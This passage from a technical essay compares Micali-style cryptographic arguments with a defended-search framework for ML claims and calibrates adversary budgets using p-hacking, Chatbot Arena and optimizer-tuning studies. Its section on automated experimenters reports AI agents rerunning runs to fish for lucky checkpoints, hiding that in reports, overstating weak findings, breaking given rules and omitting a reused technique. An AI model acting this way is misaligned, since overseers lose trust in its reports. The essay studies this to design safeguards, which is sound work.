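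In an interactive proof, the soundness bound holds even against a prover with unlimited compute. An argument is defined the same way, except that the bound only has to hold against provers that run in polynomial time. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, as did Babai independently. Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau introduced arguments a year later.

A verifier that rejects a claim p need not conclude ¬p, since the prover may have sent bad evidence. Rejection is therefore closer to a defended reasoner drawing no conclusion about p than to it concluding ¬p.

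Arguments give a weaker guarantee than proofs, but they let the verifier check more. Micali (2000), in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, notes that a limited prover can convince a fast verifier of results that an unlimited prover probably could not. This is because a verifier that knows the prover's compute is limited can safely accept kinds of evidence that an unlimited prover could fake.

### Committing to a long proof and checking a few places

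In Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol, which Micali turned into a single message, the prover wants to show that a program produces the output y on a given input. A full record of the computation would prove it, but reading the record takes about as long as running the program. Reading a few random lines is not enough, because the record could be wrong in only one line.

The prover therefore rewrites the record as a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), a longer, redundant version in which any single error shows up in many places. The verifier reads a few randomly chosen bits. An honest PCP for a true statement always passes, but if the statement is false, any string the prover writes fails with probability at least ½.

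The prover has to fix the whole string, without sending it, before it learns which bits the verifier will read. A dishonest prover that only had to answer questions about individual bits would make up each answer to suit the question.

A hash tree, invented by Ralph Merkle, makes this possible. A hash function turns a string of any length into a short one of fixed length, such as 160 bits. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same output. Collisions must exist, because there are more inputs than outputs, but with a good hash function nobody can find one in practice.

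Suppose the prover cuts the PCP into eight blocks, numbered 0 to 7. It hashes them in pairs, hashes the four results in pairs, then hashes the last two results together and sends the final value, the root, to the verifier. To reveal block 3 later, the prover sends it along with block 2, the hash of blocks 0 and 1, and the combined hash of blocks 4 to 7. The verifier recomputes the root from these values and compares it with the one it received earlier. To pass off a different block 3, the prover would need a collision in one of the hashes the verifier recomputes.

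In Kilian's protocol, the verifier waits for the root and then sends its random choice of positions. Micali replaced the verifier's message with a hash, a step that Fiat and Shamir had already used for digital signatures. The prover now works alone:

1. Run the program and record every step.
2. Rewrite the record as a PCP.
3. Build the hash tree and compute its root.
4. Hash the statement together with the root, and use the output as the random choice of positions.
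5. Send the root, the blocks at those positions, and the hashes needed to check each block.

The verifier repeats step 4, recomputes the root from each block, and runs the PCP check on the revealed bits. Step 3 must come before step 4, because a prover who knew the positions before building the tree could put suitable bits there, fill the rest with anything, and pass every time.

The resulting message is short. In *Tight Security Bounds for Micali's SNARGs*, Chiesa and Yogev calculate its size for a PCP of 2^30 bits (about 134 megabytes) whose basic check reads three bits and has an error of ½. The message is 297 kilobytes when it includes enough checks to limit a prover who makes 2^96 hash evaluations to a success probability of 2^(−96). Known PCPs are too inefficient for practical use, so working systems use a multi-round version of the same idea.

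### Why false proofs exist but are hard to find

Suppose a PCP for a false statement passes forty checks with probability 2^(−40), and the prover can make 2^160 versions of it that differ only in unimportant bits. Each version has its own Merkle root, which determines the positions the verifier checks. About one version in 2^40 passes, so roughly 2^120 messages would convince the verifier of the false statement.

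The verifier would therefore accept one message as proof that a program outputs 7 and another as proof that it outputs 8. Micali describes such systems as "deliberately inconsistent but practically indistinguishable from consistent systems". The system's security depends on how much compute it takes to find one of these messages.

Micali assumes that the hash function gives independent random outputs, and proves by contradiction that a prover making at most 2^(k/8) hash evaluations gets a false statement accepted with probability at most 2^(−k/16), where k is the length of the hash values in bits.

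1. One of those evaluations turns the final root into a choice of positions. Hold everything before it fixed, including the root, and vary only its output.
2. Each successful run reveals the bits at some positions of the PCP. Different outputs reveal different positions.
3. If two runs reveal different bits at the same position, the prover has found a collision, because two different blocks lead to the same root. This is very unlikely with so few evaluations.
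4. So, apart from rare exceptions, the revealed bits all fit into one string.
5. That string would pass the PCP check with probability above 2^(−k). But the check is designed so that no string does this when the statement is false.

For k = 480, the theorem covers provers with up to 2^60 hash evaluations and limits their chance of success to 2^(−30).

The verifier is therefore convinced by a belief about where the message came from. Micali imagines finding a message in the sand on a beach that passes the verifier's check. If wind and waves produced it, they would have been computing for billions of years, but the finder can still trust it if finding a passing message for a false claim would take much longer. Readers of a published log from a hyperparameter search also have to consider how many searches its author could have run.

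### Retrying until a false proof passes

In Micali's version, a dishonest prover can test a message before sending it. If the message fails, the prover changes one bit of the PCP, recomputes the hashes between that bit and the root, and gets a new set of positions to be checked. For a PCP of 2^30 bits, each retry takes about 30 hash evaluations.

If each attempt passes with probability at most 2^(−40), the chance that at least one of T attempts passes is at most the sum of their individual chances, which is at most T · 2^(−40). The table also gives the exact chance when the attempts are independent and each passes with probability 2^(−40), and the time T attempts take at a billion per second.

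| Attempts T | Bound T · 2^(−40) | Exact chance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a million | 0.001 seconds |
| 2^30 | 0.098% | 0.098% | 1 second |
| 2^39 | 50% | 39% | 9 minutes |
| 2^40 | 100% | 63% | 18 minutes |

An error of one in a trillion is therefore much too large when the prover can retry in private. The same error may be small enough in Kilian's version, because each attempt needs a new message from the verifier, who can stop after the first failure. *On the Security of Succinct Interactive Arguments from Vector Commitments* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound for Kilian's protocol in which the error of the PCP check is not multiplied by T.

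For Micali's version, the usual bound on the prover's total chance, with hash values of h bits, is:

T · δ + 4T²/2^h

T is the number of hash evaluations, so it is at least the number of attempts, and δ is the error of the PCP check. The second term covers attacks on the hash tree and contains T² because any two of the T outputs might collide. A prover with 2^60 evaluations has a total chance of at most 2^(−40) if each term is at most 2^(−41). That takes 101 of the three-bit checks and hash values of 163 bits. Micali's original theorem would have required 640 bits. Chiesa and Yogev showed that a single collision helps the prover very little if every hash in the tree includes its position, which reduces the hash length to 135 bits for a PCP of 2^30 bits.

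An experimenter who reruns a search until it comes out well is using the same strategy, but the two cases differ in how easily the defender can make each attempt less likely to succeed. In a cryptographic proof, an honest prover passes every check, so adding checks only makes the message longer. The defended random search also multiplies probabilities by requiring all its groups to agree, but honest researchers can fail that test. If an adversary can get its conclusion from 73% of groups, the defender needs 89 groups to reduce the adversary's chance per log to 2^(−40). A true claim that 95% of groups support would then pass only about 1% of the time.

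Micali's construction also needs all the checks to depend on one root. With forty separate trees and one check for each, a prover could retry each tree until its check passed. This would take about two attempts per tree, or eighty in all, instead of 2^40. Cooper and colleagues require a single log, which prevents the same attack.

### Comparison with t-non-deception

| | Micali's arguments | Defended random search |
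|---|---|---|
| What the adversary cannot do | make the verifier accept a false statement | bring about both B p and B ¬p |
| Form of the bound | a tiny chance of success within T hash evaluations | no certain success for both at an average cost of at most t |
| Main assumption | nobody can find collisions or predict hash outputs | the allowed distributions are similar |
| Randomness the adversary cannot control | the output of a hash function | a generator drawn after the adversary has chosen its strategy |

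The verifier can test whether the statement is true because the statement is about a computation, and the rules of the programming language determine exactly what would make it false. The PCP check relies on the fact that any record offered in support of a false statement must break one of those rules. No comparable rules determine what would make "Adam is better than SGD" false.

A researcher could still use an argument to prove that a log is genuine, meaning that the published code, run with the published settings and seed, gives the published results. Readers could check this without repeating the search. But Cooper and colleagues already assume that all logs are genuine, so such proofs would not prevent a reversal.

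The two forms of bound are easier to reconcile. Suppose a prover has at most an ε chance of success within T evaluations. By Markov's inequality, any strategy that is certain to succeed must use at least (1 − ε)T evaluations on average. A cryptographic bound therefore implies a bound on the expected number of evaluations, with almost the same budget. The reverse step needs a much larger budget, as the 50-hour deadline showed. Cryptographers can allow such margins because no one can make 2^100 attempts, whereas a few hundred searches are feasible.

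A community can enforce a limit on search settings by rejecting papers that ignore it, but a hardness assumption is a claim about what anyone will ever be able to compute, and a new algorithm can refute it. Micali points out that versions of his system with real hash functions would be meaningless if P equalled NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions also had a quick method of finding them. Estimates of how much computation an attack requires can also change suddenly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model working with one researcher cut the expected computation needed to recover a key in the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38. HAWK is a proposed digital signature scheme that experts had already reviewed for two years.

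A weaker assumption is safer but makes the messages longer. Chiesa and colleagues compare two analyses of Kilian's protocol that both target an error of 2^(−40) against adversaries of size 2^60. About 160 bits are enough if the hash function behaves like a random one, but their proof needs 309 bits if it assumes only that collisions are hard to find. The proof has to rerun the dishonest prover many times to piece together the PCP, which loosens the bound.

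### When a hash function replaces true randomness

The definition of "possible within t" no longer works as intended once everyone has agreed on a particular hash function. False proofs exist, so there is a program that simply prints one, which succeeds with certainty and makes no attempts. Nobody knows how to write this program, but Definition 5 requires only that a strategy exist. Cryptographers avoid the problem in their theorems by drawing the hash function at random after the adversary has fixed its strategy, as Cooper and colleagues do with their random-number generator. In practice the function is public from the start, so security depends on nobody having found such a program.

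Micali proved his main theorem for a random oracle, an ideal function whose outputs are independent and random. He treated the claim that a real hash function can replace the oracle as a separate conjecture. Researchers have known for decades that this replacement can fail in artificial cases.

In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that it can also fail for a proof system that appeared secure, as Matthew Green explains in *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025). Roughly, their attack uses the fact that a hash function is itself a program. A truly random challenge is unrelated to the statement being proved, but when a hash function supplies the challenge, the prover can choose a statement about a program that contains the same hash function. That program can compute the challenge in advance, and the prover can design the program so that the evidence for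 a false output passes that challenge.

This attack doesn't depend on luck, so the bound T · δ gives no protection against it. Lowering δ or lengthening the hash values would not help, because the bound assumes that the challenge is unrelated to the statement. Switching to another hash function would not help in principle either, since the prover could build the new function into the program.

Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the result exciting in theory but does not expect it to lead to practical attacks, because the programs it needs are still highly contrived. That is reassuring for a verifier who chooses the program, such as a company that sends its own code to a rented server, but less so if the prover supplies the program, because the prover can contrive it on purpose.

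## How large a budget to assume

The guarantee covers only adversaries within the budget t, so somebody has to choose t first. One way is to look at what experimenters do when they want a favourable result. Statisticians have long studied this as p-hacking, and there is now some evidence from machine learning too.

### Significance thresholds that allow for retries

McCloskey and Michaillat (2024), in *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking*, consider a researcher who repeats a study until it gives a significant result. They leave the researcher free to retry, but raise the threshold for significance enough to keep false positives within the stated error rate.

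The working-paper version, *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2020), sets out the model in detail. A deadline may end the project at any step, for instance because the money runs out. Let c be the probability that the researcher completes a step before the deadline (γ in the paper), and let s be the probability that one study comes out significant when there is no real effect.

1. The researcher goes on to another step only if the deadline has not come and the result is insignificant, which has probability c(1 − s).
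2. The chance of ever getting a significant result is therefore cs + c(1 − s)·cs + …, which adds up to cs/(1 − c(1 − s)).
3. The researcher has something to report only after completing the first study, which has probability c. Among reported studies, the share of false positives is s/(1 − c(1 − s)).
4. Setting this share equal to the intended error rate α and solving for s gives

s = α(1 − c)/(1 − αc)

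The new threshold is the value that a single test statistic exceeds with probability s.

The working paper estimates c by counting studies that never produced results. Of 249 funded social-science studies, 23 had no results, and researchers never wrote up another 45. This puts c between 72.7% and 90.8%. Medical studies followed from the approval of their protocols give a range of 76.5% to 85.6%. These estimates assume that researchers abandon studies because of outside events, and they are inaccurate if researchers abandon some because the results disappoint them. A few of the unwritten social-science studies did have strongly significant results, however.

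With c at 80% and the usual 5% significance level, about 21% of reported studies of a nonexistent effect would be significant. Lowering s to about 1% brings this back to 5%. McCloskey and Michaillat give the same rule for medicine, one fifth of the usual significance level. For an ordinary two-sided test, this raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.6. A study designed to detect a real effect 80% of the time would then need about 50% more data to keep that chance.

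The correction amounts to dividing α by the average number of attempts, which is 4.8 when c is 80%. This is like a Bonferroni correction, except that the number of tests comes from the model because nobody observes it.

The budget in this calibration is about five studies, but it depends heavily on how easily the researcher can try again. As c approaches 1, a false positive at the old threshold becomes certain and the corrected threshold grows without limit, much as an unlimited t would leave no defence. The working paper concludes that thresholds should be higher in fields where retrying is easy and for teams with more time, money or staff. Hyperparameter searches that take an hour and need no patients are among the easiest research to retry.

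### The same attempts, measured in groups

Raising the threshold makes each attempt less likely to succeed, and so does requiring R groups to agree in the defended random search. We can compare the two directly by counting attempts.

Suppose the adversary can start M logs. The proof of Theorem 1 shows that, for at least one of p and ¬p, no allowed distribution leads a group to that claim more than 1/(1 + x) of the time, where x = exp(−γK). A log of R groups then leads B_* to the claim with probability at most 1/(1 + x)^R, and the chance that any of the M logs does so is at most M/(1 + x)^R. The table gives the values needed to keep this chance at or below 5% when γK = 1.

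| Attempts | Significance threshold, in standard errors | Groups per log |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 15 |
| 27 | 3.1 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.5 | 54 |

Both columns grow slowly, so overestimating the number of attempts does limited harm, apart from the difficulty of getting more groups to agree.

However, the two methods guard against different errors. The groups limit contradiction, while the threshold limits how often researchers report an effect that does not exist. The threshold therefore concerns truth, as t-soundness does, but it controls an average over many studies.

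The threshold also depends on there being no real effect in any attempt. The working paper lets the researcher change the regression model between attempts. Each model then has its own null hypothesis, and the error rate holds if all of these hypotheses are true. In the MNIST experiment, the corresponding hypotheses would be that Nesterov and heavy ball do equally well on each grid. Both are probably false, because each method probably does better on one of the two grids. With enough seeds, each grid's result would therefore pass even a threshold of 5.5.

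### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The adversary's simplest strategy is to run many searches and erase most of them. A well-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a question, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model and publishes a ranking.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. They traced 27 private versions tested between January and March 2025 to Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that handle images. They found none from academic laboratories.

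To see how much this helps, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 the first time and 1069 the second, and four other models ranked in between. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The gap between the identical copies is smaller than the margin of error, which was about 20 points either way for each score. An experimenter who can discard scores benefits from this noise. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points above its true level on average. Meta's 27 versions were presumably not identical, so picking the best of them would also have found a somewhat better model, but the published score would still be too high for that model.

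The team discloses that several members worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the same site, and that the study began after they noticed that their model appeared in fewer contests than its rivals. The count of private versions comes from a sample of contests and is probably too low.

Twenty-seven attempts is more than five times the figure from the p-hacking model, even though each attempt was a version of a large language model, which is expensive to make. Scoring them cost the companies little because the site's users voted. Someone comparing optimizers on a small dataset could make far more attempts.

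Readers of published results should also count other people's attempts. Suppose forty teams each make the same comparison once, and only those with a striking result publish. Nobody has erased a log on purpose, but the striking result had forty chances to occur. A reader should therefore set t to cover the compute the whole field could use on the question, which may be much more than one team's budget.

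### Baselines that nobody tuned

Choosing search settings can take even less compute than hiding results. A team with a new optimizer can tune it carefully and save compute by running the old one with settings copied from an earlier paper.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage of training a language model. The standard optimizer for pretraining is AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate rule, called weight decay, that keeps shrinking the parameters. Many papers have proposed replacements and reported that they train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

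Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer one hyperparameter at a time. For each hyperparameter, they tried every value on a grid and kept a new value if it lowered the error measure by more than 0.003. They repeated this until nothing improved. They did this for six combinations of model size and amount of data, retuned only the sensitive hyperparameters for six more, and extrapolated the best values to the largest model.

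| Comparison | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| New optimizers over AdamW, as most earlier papers reported | 1.4 to 2 times |
| AdamW over itself, after tuning only the learning rate of a widely copied recipe | up to 2 times |
| Best new optimizers over well-tuned AdamW, small models | at most 1.4 times |
| Best new optimizers over well-tuned AdamW, 1.2 billion parameters | about 1.1 times |

The second row explains much of the first. The copied recipe came from GPT-3, a 2020 language model, and at least five papers had used the recipe as the baseline for a model of about 100 million parameters. A poor learning rate for AdamW was enough to give its competitor a twofold speed-up. One earlier paper, on an optimizer called Soap, used a separately tuned baseline, and its reported speed-up of 1.4 was among the closest to what Wen and colleagues found.

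Giving both optimizers the same settings does not make the comparison fair either. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. In one of the larger experiments, doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value removed most of its lead over Mars. The stopping point matters too, because the ranking of two optimizers can change several times as the learning rate falls towards the end of training.

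These results set a minimum for t, which is enough compute to tune the losing method as carefully as the winning one. A smaller budget protects against very little. For example, an adversary can reverse the claim that a new optimizer is twice as fast just by trying several learning rates for AdamW on a small model, so a defended reasoner with even that budget would have withheld the claim.

More careful tuning does not guarantee agreement. Semenov and colleagues ran a similar benchmark at about the same time and found Mars ahead of Muon, another new optimizer, whereas Wen and colleagues found Muon ahead. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to batch size. Their batches held at least 400,000 tokens (pieces of text), while the other team's most thoroughly tuned runs used 20,000 or 100,000. Each team had reasons to choose the batch size that suited its hardware. An adversary free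 to choose the batch size could produce either ranking.

Wen and colleagues tuned one hyperparameter at a time, so they could also have missed values that help only when combined, such as those of Adam's ε and learning rate.

### Automated experimenters

AI agents can now plan experiments, write the code and run it without supervision, so retrying a search takes less human time.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours on a single AI processor) to invent a new technique for post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. The test compared their methods with SDPO, a recently published technique that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

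Both models reported better results than that. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, so that random variation would sometimes make a useless method look good. Their transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing the reruns "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model. Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all.

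This is the strategy of rerunning a search with a new seed until it comes out well. The test covered only one task and two models. Owen and Bye leave open how much the agents were cheating and how much they were confused, but the answer doesn't affect the choice of t. The agents found nothing comparable to the human technique, but they needed no new ideas to keep rerunning a search until they got a lucky result.

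Suppose a defender wants to keep such an agent's chance of success below 5%. The agent's 3,000 GPU-hours are a deadline, so t has to be twenty times as large, or 60,000 GPU-hours. If one group of trials takes 20 GPU-hours, t is equivalent to 3,000 groups. With γK = 1, the sharper condition requires 17 groups in the defended log, or 22 if the agent may abandon a search as soon as one group disagrees. The defender would use 340 or 440 GPU-hours, so an honest researcher could run the defence with at most about 15% of the agent's compute.

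Agents do not always use their whole budget. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for its own model usage, and further credits for experiments. The papers' authors graded the results as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In both cases the agent had spent less than half of the $3,000.

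The agents also tested their hypotheses on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated, got negative results, and presented these as real findings, although the tests were too weak to show much. When automated reviews criticized the design, they added caveats and continued. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the two questions. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, which may have lowered the grades, though Kirgis and colleagues consider both rejections clear-cut.

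No value of t protects against a badly chosen dataset, because the 2021 framework fixes the dataset in advance. The framework also doesn't account for misleading prose. In Epoch AI's test, a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it had probably seen in training. Its report did not mention SDPO. That omission might mislead a human reader, but not a reasoner who looks only at logs.

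Agents may also make Definition 5 more realistic. The definition counts a strategy as available even if nobody would think of it, but an agent that has read the later literature can try the trick with Adam's ε immediately.

### Restricting what the experimenter may do

A large t costs the general defended reasoner many of its conclusions. The main alternative is to take away some of the adversary's moves.

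**Fixed search ranges.** A benchmark can set the tuning rules in advance. In AlgoPerf, a public competition between training algorithms, entrants declare their search ranges beforehand and tune under common rules, so they can't choose search settings after seeing the results. If a benchmark goes further and allows only one distribution, γ is zero. Defending against an adversary with 27 attempts then requires 10 groups instead of 21, and defending against one with 1,000 attempts requires 15 instead of 32.

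There is some evidence that such rules help. Wen and colleagues note that the AlgoPerf results resemble theirs in that AdamW loses to optimizers that multiply the gradient by a matrix, and to methods such as Nesterov momentum. The two comparisons, both with controlled tuning, broadly agreed even though they used different tasks. But the disagreement over Muon and Mars suggests that the rules also need to fix the batch size. A benchmark can also fix the wrong range, for instance by holding Adam's ε at its default.

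Fixed ranges also leave erasing untouched. The experimenter can still rerun the permitted search with new seeds and publish the best outcome.

In preregistration, researchers publish their search settings and their rule for drawing conclusions before they run anything. This prevents them from changing the grid after an unwelcome result, but they can still register a bad grid. The 2017 team could have registered its grid in good faith and would have got the same result.

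The evidence on this is indirect. In medicine, reviewers followed 4,563 approved studies with known outcomes and found that researchers never started 658 of them. They could count those 658 only because each study was on record before it was due to start. Registration therefore makes missing studies visible, but this count doesn't show whether registration changes the conclusions people publish.

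A plan helps only if the experimenter follows it, and agents may not. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents explicit rules on how long to explore, how often to get reviews and how long the paper could be, and the agents broke all three. Software that blocks unregistered searches would be more reliable than an instruction.

**Publishing every run** prevents anyone from hiding a run by erasing it. Singh and colleagues recommend this for Chatbot Arena, where every score would become permanent on submission and each provider could test only a few versions at a time, for example three. They couldn't try the rule, but their test with identical copies suggests how it would help. Readers who saw both scores, 1052 and 1069, would know how much of a model's score might be luck. They could also correct for the true number of attempts instead of guessing it.

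Epoch AI's test is better evidence that complete records help. Owen and Bye could discount the lucky reruns because they had the transcripts. A reader with only Sol's report would have had no reason to suspect those reruns. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) uses the same idea to test whether automated research systems try several models on the test data and report only the best. It requires the systems to keep a version-controlled log of every trial. Somebody still has to read such logs, and Owen and Bye had to check each result by hand.

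Publishing everything does not prevent unequal tuning. A team that runs AdamW once, with a copied learning rate, has nothing to hide. (If erasing becomes impossible, the defended reasoner also needs the repaired definition, which considers what an adversary could have done starting from no logs.)

The rule is easiest to enforce where someone else runs the evaluation, as Chatbot Arena does. Researchers using their own machines can try many searches in private and register or publish only the one that worked. An outside party could make them rerun the search with new seeds, but that would catch only results that were due to chance.
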